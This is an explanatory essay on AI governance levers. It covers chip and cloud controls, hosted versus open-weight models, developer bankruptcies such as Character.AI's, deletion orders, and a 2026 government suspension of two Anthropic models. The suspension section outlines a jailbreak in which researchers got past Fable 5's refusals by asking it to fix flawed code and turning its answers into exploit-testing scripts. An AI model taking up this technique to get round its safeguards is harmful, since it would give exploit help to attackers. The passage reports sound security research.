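# Governing deployed AI systems or governing their developers: which measures work

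## What does it mean to govern an AI system rather than the company that made it?

AI governance is the mix of laws, company policies and technical controls that shape what artificial intelligence can do and what people do with it. Some measures apply to developers, the organisations that train AI models. A government can regulate a developer, restructure it, split it up or dissolve it. Other measures apply to the models once they exist, such as cutting off the chips they run on or limiting how a bank may use them to decide on loans. The two approaches overlap a good deal while a model is stored only on its developer's servers. They overlap less once someone else has a copy, because a trained model is a large file of numbers that other people can keep using whatever happens to the developer.

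People who work on AI policy often use the word "lever" for a point at which a government, company or other body can intervene to change what an AI system can do or what people use it for. Which levers exist depends on the steps between manufacturing the chips and delivering a model to its users.

### From chips to users

Modern AI starts with specialised chips. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Cloud companies put the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, or "compute". Developers use compute to train models. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

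Most of the computation used to train a model goes into pre-training, when tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process text, images and sound for weeks or months. During this process, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units. Further training refines the weights, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters like. Anyone who has the finished weights and the model's code can run the model and alter it.

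Inference is running a trained model to get answers or actions from it. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, the chips compute a reply without changing the model's weights. Training and inference use much the same hardware, which makes it hard to stop one without affecting the other. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, calls for research into ways to distinguish the two on the chip, so that safe inference could continue under a limit on training.

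Few people use an AI model on its own. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Other firms build their own applications on models they did not train. Regulators can intervene in at least one way at each stage, from the model to the finished application.

| Link | Who acts there | Example of a lever |
|---|---|---|
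| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, ASML | Export controls on chips and on the machines that make them |
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud | Know-your-customer rules, which oblige a provider to establish who its customers are |
| Training | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral | Duties to test models, or to keep dangerous material out of training data |
| Weights | The developer, or download sites such as Hugging Face | Security against theft; removal of published copies |
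| Hosting | The developer or a cloud partner | Blocking requests, closing accounts, switching the model off |
| Applications | Banks, hospitals, software firms | Rules for a particular use, such as lending |
| Users | People and organisations | Penalties for harmful use |

The industry is less neatly divided than the table suggests. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace which companies supply which, and found that some firms occupy several links in the chain. OpenAI does research, sells access to its models and runs its own chatbot. Models also reach users through other companies. IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, and the data indicate that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence with Microsoft Azure. A regulator who wanted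 to change what happened at the end of such a chain could choose among several companies, none of which can see the whole chain.

Governance measures tend to work best where there are few firms. Cen and colleagues measured how concentrated recorded business relationships were among companies in different parts of the AI industry. Among 740 companies in chips and computing, the concentration equalled that of a market with about 18 equal firms. The equivalent was about 28 firms for the 1,204 companies dealing in models, and 38 for the 559 data suppliers, which were the least concentrated. These figures count relationships in public documents, found by a search that began from 36 model providers, so they are a rough guide to who is well connected and little help in judging whether a customer could switch suppliers. Still, they fit the view in *The Closing Window* that the narrow chip supply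 chain is "a governance asset" because new chips are easier to track when they come from few sources.

Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of workshops on regulating the most advanced AI models, suggested know-your-customer rules for very large users of compute to complement rules for developers. They also warned that burdensome rules might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which would be much harder to oversee.

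### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model is one whose weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control. Users send requests and get answers back. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify. (People often call these models "open source", which usually claims too much, since most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves.)

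Hosted models offer different degrees of access. In Bengio and colleagues' scheme, users can reach Midjourney's image generator only through the company's own interface. Outside programmers can send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4 from their own software, and OpenAI lets customers adapt GPT-5 with extra training, or fine-tuning, without releasing the weights to them. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are not limited to hosted access, because anyone can download the weights.

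The distinction between closed models and published weights matters more for control than any other. The host of a closed model can fix a fault once for every user, but nobody can do that for published weights. Download sites can remove copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person may already have one, and the developer can't make anyone install a safer version. Safeguards are also easier to remove from a model on the user's own machine.

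A model's weights can also become public without the company choosing to release them openly. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and within a week it had leaked online, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

A developer trains a model, and a deployer runs it or builds it into a service. These are often different parties, though OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. When a shop builds a customer-service bot on another company's model, the shop is the deployer and its customer is the user, who may not know which model is answering.

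According to *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a study of how written instructions steer AI, the provider of a hosted model usually sets baseline rules, the application's builder adds instructions within them, and the user's preferences come last. This order can collapse when a model's weights are open, because one person can download the model, deploy it, use it and retrain it, with nobody above them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a catalogue of twenty ways to govern inference, treats the fine-tuner as a separate role because retraining can remove controls that the developer built into the model.

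### The developer, the model or the use

The usual targets of AI regulation are the developer, the model and the use. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of each and favours regulating the developer.

A law aimed at the developer applies because of some feature of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. The duties can then extend to the whole organisation, including how it vets staff and guards secrets.

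A law aimed at the model applies because of one of the model's features, most often the amount of compute used to train it. California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It would have required their developers to submit plans for testing and for reducing the risk of catastrophic harm.

A law that governs the use of AI applies because of what someone does with it, regardless of who built it. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and business users to prepare risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to things such as jobs, insurance or banking.

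The labels "system" and "developer" describe what triggers a law, which may differ from who must comply with it. SB 1047 defined its scope by the model but placed its duties on the developer.

Most such laws need a numerical threshold to separate those they cover from those they don't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that AI thresholds have mostly been based on training compute. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act, and was 10²⁶ in an executive order by US President Biden, which the government has since revoked. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but Ansari points out that neither threshold counts inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions. A model can often do more when it has tools or more computing time for each question. In his example, a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that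 answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts and reasons at length. A threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. Toner and Fist compare the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into small ones.

### Capability and risk

Capability is what a system can do and how well it does it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. People easily confuse the two, but a measure can reduce one without changing the other.

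Bernardi and colleagues break the path to harm into steps. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Their example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write scam emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm is the break-in, and the wider damage comes when the criminal sells the stolen designs to a hostile state.

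A developer could try to limit capability by training models to be bad at writing scam emails. A manufacturer targeted by them could reduce the risk without changing the model by teaching its staff to spot scams, letting only a few people open sensitive files, and planting false documents among the real ones. Blocking a criminal's account also reduces risk because it lowers the odds that this person succeeds, but the capability remains in the world as long as any available system has it.

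Risk is what most people ultimately care about, but it is much harder to measure than capability. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable for a rule like that. They would use compute as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safety measures, with risk estimates helping to set those thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that developers already use capability as a proxy for risk. Much of the evidence about AI safety therefore concerns what models can do, and linking that to actual harm takes further argument.

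### How much harm a lever avoids

A control can work very well on everything it sees and still prevent rather little harm. A simple product shows why:

Harm avoided = share of harmful use that passes through the control point × share of that use which the control blocks × share of blocked users who find no adequate substitute

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts to write scam emails with AI. (The numbers here are illustrative.) Of these, 800 go through hosted chatbots that carry a classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and blocks those it judges harmful. The other 200 happen on downloaded models, where there is no classifier. The classifier blocks 90% of the attempts it sees, or 720. Of the people behind those 720, 30% give up and the rest find another model that does the job. That leaves 216 attempts that never succeed anywhere:

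0.8 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.216

So a control that blocks 90% of the attempts it screens removes about 22% of the harm. Of the remaining attempts, 200 never reached the classifier, 80 got past it, and 504 moved elsewhere.

Even a classifier that caught every attempt would raise the figure only to 24%. If instead the share of blocked users with no alternative doubled to 60%, the figure would also double, to about 43%. Substitution, the switch from a restricted system to another that serves the same purpose, lowers the figure most in this example. It is also the hardest factor to observe, because the provider can't see blocked users once they go elsewhere.

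The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally harmful. This overstates the control's benefit if the most dangerous users are also the most persistent, and slightly understates it if the substitute works less well than the original, so that users who switch do less harm.

The formula leaves out how quickly a measure takes effect and how long the effect lasts. A host can change a filter for all its users at once, whereas a rule about training data affects only models that haven't been trained yet. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020; two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A barrier that depends on training being expensive weakens at about that pace.

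A filter that refuses virology questions might hinder a would-be bioterrorist, but it can also hinder a student revising for an exam or a scientist working on a vaccine. Two controls that each avoid 22% of the harm could differ widely in how many legitimate users they turn away.

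## What happens to an AI system when its developer is dissolved, sold or broken up?

A developer's assets and staff can end up in different places. The company holds the model's weights and either owns its chips or rents them from a cloud company. Its staff know how to train the next model, and they can resign. The company also holds its users' accounts and conversations, and licences, some of which let partners run its models. If the company disappears, a model can keep working as long as someone else has the weights and pays for the chips.

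A failing American company often files under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, which lets it keep operating while it reorganises or looks for buyers. With a judge's approval, it can sell its assets "free and clear", so people with claims against the company are paid from the proceeds and generally can't pursue the buyer. The aim is to raise money for creditors, which gives the company a reason to sell a working AI model rather than delete it.

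In a forced split, a court divides one company into several, usually because it has broken competition law. Splitting an AI developer is awkward because model weights are so easy to copy. When the American telephone monopoly AT&T broke up in 1984, each local exchange could go to only one successor. A court could give an AI developer's weights to one successor or a copy to each. If each got a copy, several companies would run the same system.

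If a government nationalises a company by taking its shares, the company keeps its property and only its owner changes. Dissolution ends the company's legal existence. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a court can revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers. Someone then winds up the business, pays its debts and distributes the remaining assets, including the model weights.

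| Part of the developer | Bankruptcy | Forced split | Nationalisation | Court-ordered dissolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Usually to the best bidder | To one successor, or a copy to each | To the state | To a buyer, creditor or shareholder, unless the court orders deletion |
| Chips and cloud contracts | The buyer takes on the contracts it wants | The successors share or renegotiate them | To the state, where its authority reaches | The contracts end and the chips serve other customers |
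| Staff | To the buyer, a rival or a new firm | To a successor, or elsewhere | To the state project, or elsewhere | To rivals and new firms |
| User data | To the buyer, within privacy law and the court's conditions | To whichever successor runs the product | To the state | To a buyer, or deleted |
| Licences held by partners | Partners can often keep using what they licensed | Depends on the court's order | The state inherits the company's obligations, or tries to cancel them | Depends on the contract |

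A court or government can transfer any part of an AI developer, including the model weights, except its staff, who choose where to work next.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI ran a service where people talked to chatbots that played characters, many of them from fiction. It had more than 20 million monthly users, according to The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the parties settled in October 2026. Kentucky's attorney general also sued, seeking civil penalties and a court order to stop the company deploying the chatbot at all.

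Much of Character.AI's talent had left before it failed. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed its technology. Two years later Disney hired Karandeep Anand, the chief executive who followed them, as its chief technology officer. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, ten days after Anand officially started at Disney. Disney then budgeted about $180 million over three years for 66 more recruits from the company, Lang reported in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (2026). The company had employed about 86 people at the end of September.

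Disney also offered $20 million for some of Character.AI's legal claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property. The licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

Character.AI asked the court for permission to sell its assets free and clear of claims, according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On November 14 it chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain liabilities. Character.AI also asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). Faisal later identified the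 bidder's owner as Octave Fund I, a venture fund run by a New York investment firm.

The sale contract favored the buyer. Character.AI's promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators expired once the sale closed. The deal depended on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The order also had to shield the buyer from liability for anything the chatbots had said to users before the sale, and it could not impose duties the buyer had not accepted.

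The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets on November 20. The sale would cover the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some of the children had talked to the bots about self-harm. The buyer would have had no duty to delete users' data on request, as Duncan (2026) pointed out for Oregon's Department of Justice in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*. The states asked the court to reject the terms or at least keep children's conversations and other sensitive data out of the sale. They also argued that anyone taking over the platform must have the safeguards that state consumer protection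 and companion chatbot laws require.

Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 bankruptcy auction for Character.ai's app and ongoing business with a bid worth more than $32 million, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai had once been worth over $1 billion, but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by the time it filed for bankruptcy.

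According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer would get the brand, website, apps, AI models and user information, so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption". Character.ai said that under-18 users' accounts and any associated data would not transfer, but it did not say whether it would delete them. Both sales still needed the judge's approval at a hearing set for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

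The states' objection probably contributed to the change, although the company did not credit them with it. Two weeks before the auction, the signed contract did not exclude children's accounts. But the exclusion covers only accounts and data, and the models are a separate item on the list. Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions. If children's chats were in the training data, the new owner will get whatever the models learned from them, even though the chats are excluded.

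The company collapsed and most of its staff left, but the chatbots were due to continue under an owner with no stated experience of running them. The useful measures for protecting lonely teenagers from what the chatbots might say were those aimed at the service, such as the ban on open-ended chats for under-18s that Character.AI had introduced a year earlier under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. The bankruptcy put that kind of rule at risk because the old company's promises don't automatically bind the new owner. State law applies to whoever runs the service, and the attorneys general can enforce it.

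### How capability moves while the company survives

In November 2023, Microsoft came close to hiring most of OpenAI's staff without buying the company. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17. By Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman to lead a new research team, and it soon made clear that other OpenAI staff could follow. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back in charge within five days, under a mostly new board.

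OpenAI's models stayed in service throughout the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal. If the staff had left, Microsoft would have been in a strong position to continue, since it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres that the models depended on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that his company had the rights, people, computing power and data to carry on if OpenAI vanished. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and in principle even to let the company fail, but it had no practical way to stop him and the staff from building the same kind of system elsewhere.

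Four months later, a move like the one threatened took place at another company. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection, which developed the chatbot Pi. It also paid reportedly around $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Inflection survived, with a new chief executive and a plan to sell AI to businesses, and Pi stayed online. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger, even though nobody had bought the company, and cleared it that September.

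It is hard to contain a capability by acting on a particular firm, because if a government blocks a takeover, the buyer may still hire the team and license the model's weights. A merger authority can treat such a deal as a merger, as Britain's did, but it assesses whether the deal harms competition, not whether the model is safe under the buyer's control.

For an existing model, the licence matters more than the staff, because a licensee that receives the weights can run them without help from the people who trained them. The staff matter for repairing the current model and building the next one.

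### Orders to delete a model

One remedy against a company, which American regulators sometimes call algorithmic disgorgement, does apply to the model itself. It requires a company that obtained data unlawfully to destroy the data and whatever it built with them. The rationale is that a fine alone would let the company keep the benefit of what it took.

In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied consumer protection law to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The order covered algorithms and equations derived from the data. The firm had already gone bankrupt and shut down, so there was little left for the order to apply to.

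In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had used pictures from customers of its photo storage app to develop facial recognition. Everalbum had to destroy the models and algorithms it had built with biometric information from the app. A 2022 order against WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo concerned Kurbo's weight-loss programme for children. The companies had to delete specified children's data and any models built with personal information that the programme had collected from children under 13. In 2023 the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops. That settlement also required Rite Aid to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms made from them.

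In their objection to the Character.AI sale, the attorneys general cited FTC deletion cases and asked the judge to exclude both the sensitive data and the models trained on it. Jones, who supports the request, argues that neither deleting the chats nor modifying the models afterwards would prove that the information was gone, because a model can retain personal information from its training and people can sometimes extract it. A court could identify which models to examine, since Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it kept records of the sources of each model's training data. Jones adds that the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, sees erasing a model as one possible response when a company has used personal data illegally.

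A deletion order can work well on a hosted model. If the developer deletes the only copy, nobody can use the model again. But there may be backups, and cloud partners or licensees may hold copies. The order binds the company it names. Rite Aid's duty to notify third parties extends the order's reach a little, but a notice is weaker than an order, and the company can't notify a holder it can't identify. Once a developer has published the weights, deleting its own copy has almost no effect on who can run the model.

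Deletion orders also address only the misuse of data, so they do not apply to a model merely because it is dangerous. A company can usually train a replacement on data it obtained lawfully. This is cheap for a small classifier but very expensive for a leading general-purpose model, so the same order could be a nuisance to one firm and ruin another. Character.AI might have been somewhere in between, since it had said in 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models, and a buyer could run the same characters on one of those.

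A regulator who wanted to shut down a dangerous hosted model permanently would have to get the developer, its cloud providers and its licensees all to delete it. None of the FTC's cases was on that scale.

### OpenAI's restructuring

Governments can also change how a developer is owned and run while leaving the business intact. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. When it proposed turning the subsidiary into a more conventional company, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say because they supervise charities in their states. In September 2025 they wrote to OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review" (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025, *Too Much Chatter?*). The letter also raised reports of inappropriate chatbot conversations with children and of suicides linked to such conversations.

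OpenAI completed its recapitalisation on October 28, 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and its licence to OpenAI's models now ran to 2032. The two attorneys general did not object but obtained conditions. The most relevant condition concerns the Foundation's safety and security committee, which can require the company to take precautions and halt the release of a model.

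None of this altered a model already in use. ChatGPT ran on the same weights on October 29 as on October 27. The committee's power could matter a good deal for later models, if its members use it. The extended licence, by contrast, gives a second company a durable right to the technology whatever OpenAI's board decides.

The review may have had an indirect effect on ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, while the attorneys general were still deciding whether to object. But it's hard to say how much the review contributed, because the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide had sued the company in August, and OpenAI announced the controls a few days before the letter arrived.

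Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, challenged its change of structure in court. His first suit, filed in California in February 2024, included two demands that would have affected a deployed system. He wanted OpenAI to make its research and technology available to the public, which could have turned a hosted model into an open-weight one. No later ruling could have undone that release. He also wanted the court to declare that GPT-4 was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that broadly matches human abilities. That declaration would have put GPT-4 outside Microsoft's licence.

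Musk dropped that suit in June 2024 and brought another in federal court in August. The new case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, concerned whether OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given money. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case awaited trial, so it could go ahead that October. The parties disputed who should control OpenAI and who owed money to whom. A ruling for either side would leave the weights on the same servers with the same filters, though it could change who decides about the next model.

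### Breaking up or nationalising developers

Some critics of the industry make a serious case for going much further. A few companies decide what the most capable models will do, whom they serve and at what price. Nobody elected these companies' executives, and as AI takes over more work, whoever controls the models gains control of a large part of the economy. Competition law and public ownership are the traditional answers to private power on that scale.

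This argument does apply to existing systems. If two successors hosted the same model, a single chief executive could no longer cut off every customer or quietly adjust every answer. But the split would also reduce safety, because a user refused by one successor could try the other. In the scam-email example, a classifier removed about 22% of the harm when 30% of blocked users gave up. If half of the users who gave up instead got what they wanted from the other successor, the figure would fall to about 11%.

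The second argument is about racing. A developer that expects a rival to release first has a reason to cut its testing short, and managers who would like to slow down may feel that they can't. Merging the leading developers into one public project would ease that pressure, at least within one country, while breaking them up would increase it by creating more competitors. People sometimes propose both remedies together, and anyone who does needs to say which danger worries them more. A slower race improves the models that developers have yet to train but doesn't change the ones already in use.

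Of the arguments for public ownership, control of the weights applies most directly to systems that exist now. A government that owned a hosted model could guard the weights against theft, refuse to publish them, restrict who used the model or switch it off, without having to persuade a company whose income depended on doing otherwise. This is an advantage over regulation, which always depends on someone else's cooperation. But the government would have to find every copy of the weights. If it had taken over OpenAI after the recapitalisation, it would still have had to deal with Microsoft's licence and with any data centres abroad, where it has less authority.

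Opponents of nationalisation reply that it would concentrate power further. The state already has the police, the army and the tax office, and an unscrupulous government with exclusive control of the best AI might be more dangerous than several competing companies that answer to courts. The objection applies to existing models as much as to future ones, since a government could misuse a seized model immediately. Its strength depends on the government, and on whether courts and legislatures could restrain the government's use of the model.

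A government that ran an AI system might also end up regulating itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974, largely because people had stopped trusting it to do both. A ministry that had staked its reputation on a national AI project would be similarly tempted to play down a fault.

Critics of public ownership also expect a state project to be slower and less inventive than private firms, and they warn that foreign developers would keep building AI. People who want AI to slow down may see the first objection as a benefit. The objection about foreign developers is harder to dismiss, because a government can nationalise only companies within its jurisdiction.

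Staff can leave, which is a problem for both remedies. Microsoft took a few days to arrange jobs for nearly all of OpenAI's staff, and Disney hired about three-quarters of Character.AI's staff around the time of Character.AI's bankruptcy. A government that seized a developer would get the whole current model, but to get the next one it would have to give the engineers a reason to stay or prevent them from working for anyone else. Few democracies would try the latter in peacetime.

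## Can a model that runs on its developer's servers be switched off?

A government can order a developer to turn off a model that runs on the developer's servers, and the developer can comply within hours. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release, and by that night no customer anywhere could use them.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

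Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations, through a defensive cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking, along with many probably harmless ones. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

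Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", or a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper, explains the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security problems. When it refused, they asked it to fix the code instead, then used several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

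On Friday, June 12, officials telephoned Anthropic and asked it to take Fable 5 down. A source close to the company said the officials gave it 90 minutes and no details of the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fable 5 was still up when a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it.

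Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to Fable 5 for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the cutoff with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, the script got an error message with a recommendation to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. Anthropic's other models kept working.

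Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). His letter exempted foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but did not mention Fable 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

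In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to DW. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but blocks harmless coding requests more often too. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

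### The dispute over the danger

Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Other officials focused on the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said publicly that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the administration had demonstrated a jailbreak that amounted to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (summarised in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Administration officials also said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities.

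Anthropic denies almost all of this. People close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one exploit demonstration.

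Anthropic wants its product back online, so it is not a neutral judge, but its claims are specific enough for anyone with Amazon's paper to check. Moussouris, who got the paper from Anthropic, reached a similar view, writing that the prompts worked because they were ordinary defensive requests of the sort that security teams make every day. The government has not published evidence for its much stronger claim about Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic says the government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On this particular jailbreak, then, Anthropic has the stronger argument.

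The government still had reason to worry. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind filters, and outsiders had got past one within three days. Anthropic itself says that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If someone had found a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, the public would have had something close to Mythos. Nobody had reported one by June 30, but on June 12 officials couldn't know whether someone would.

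Many security professionals thought the order did more harm than the jailbreak. Within two days, more than 80 of them, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. Moussouris mainly argued that removing the ability Amazon had found would make the model worse at repairing software. A defender has to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and the test often resembles an attack. She had seen this problem with export rules before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments about which goods to control, added "intrusion software" to its list in such broad terms that the rules also covered researchers reporting flaws to the companies responsible, and she then spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

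Politics made the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out one company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. He also said that no other department had reviewed it, because the rules did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

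### How much harm the shutdown avoided

Technically, the shutdown worked very well. It covered all use of both models, including through the cloud companies that resell them, and blocked all of it. How much harm it avoided therefore depended on the last factor in the earlier formula, whether blocked users could find an adequate substitute.

On June 13, a criminal who wanted what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5 could have got it from GPT-5.5, from other Claude models that Anthropic had left running, or from a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.7, which no American order could switch off. Almost every blocked user had an alternative, so blocking them prevented almost no harm, however quickly Anthropic acted.

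Anthropic says no other model could match Mythos's full abilities, so a user who could unlock them would have had no substitute during the 19-day shutdown. Whether the order prevented much harm therefore depends almost entirely on whether anyone was close to unlocking them, and there is no public evidence that anyone was.

The shutdown also gained little time. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. In a follow-up article in July, Moussouris wrote that the shutdown had inconvenienced but not slowed Chinese developers, who train their models partly on the outputs of American ones.

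Lutnick's letter harmed people the government had no quarrel with. It was aimed at foreigners, but American customers also lost Fable 5, and defenders in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. European officials complained that they now depended on decisions in Washington. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign employees could have locked out some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem. Anthropic could have avoided much of this unintended harm if it had been able to tell its users apart.

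The order may have influenced other developers more than it influenced hackers. On June 26, the day Commerce partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a short list of government-approved partners. An executive order of June 2 had already set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies that ignored the scheme now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal". Having seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days, other developers have good reason to take part.

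### Is using a hosted model an export?

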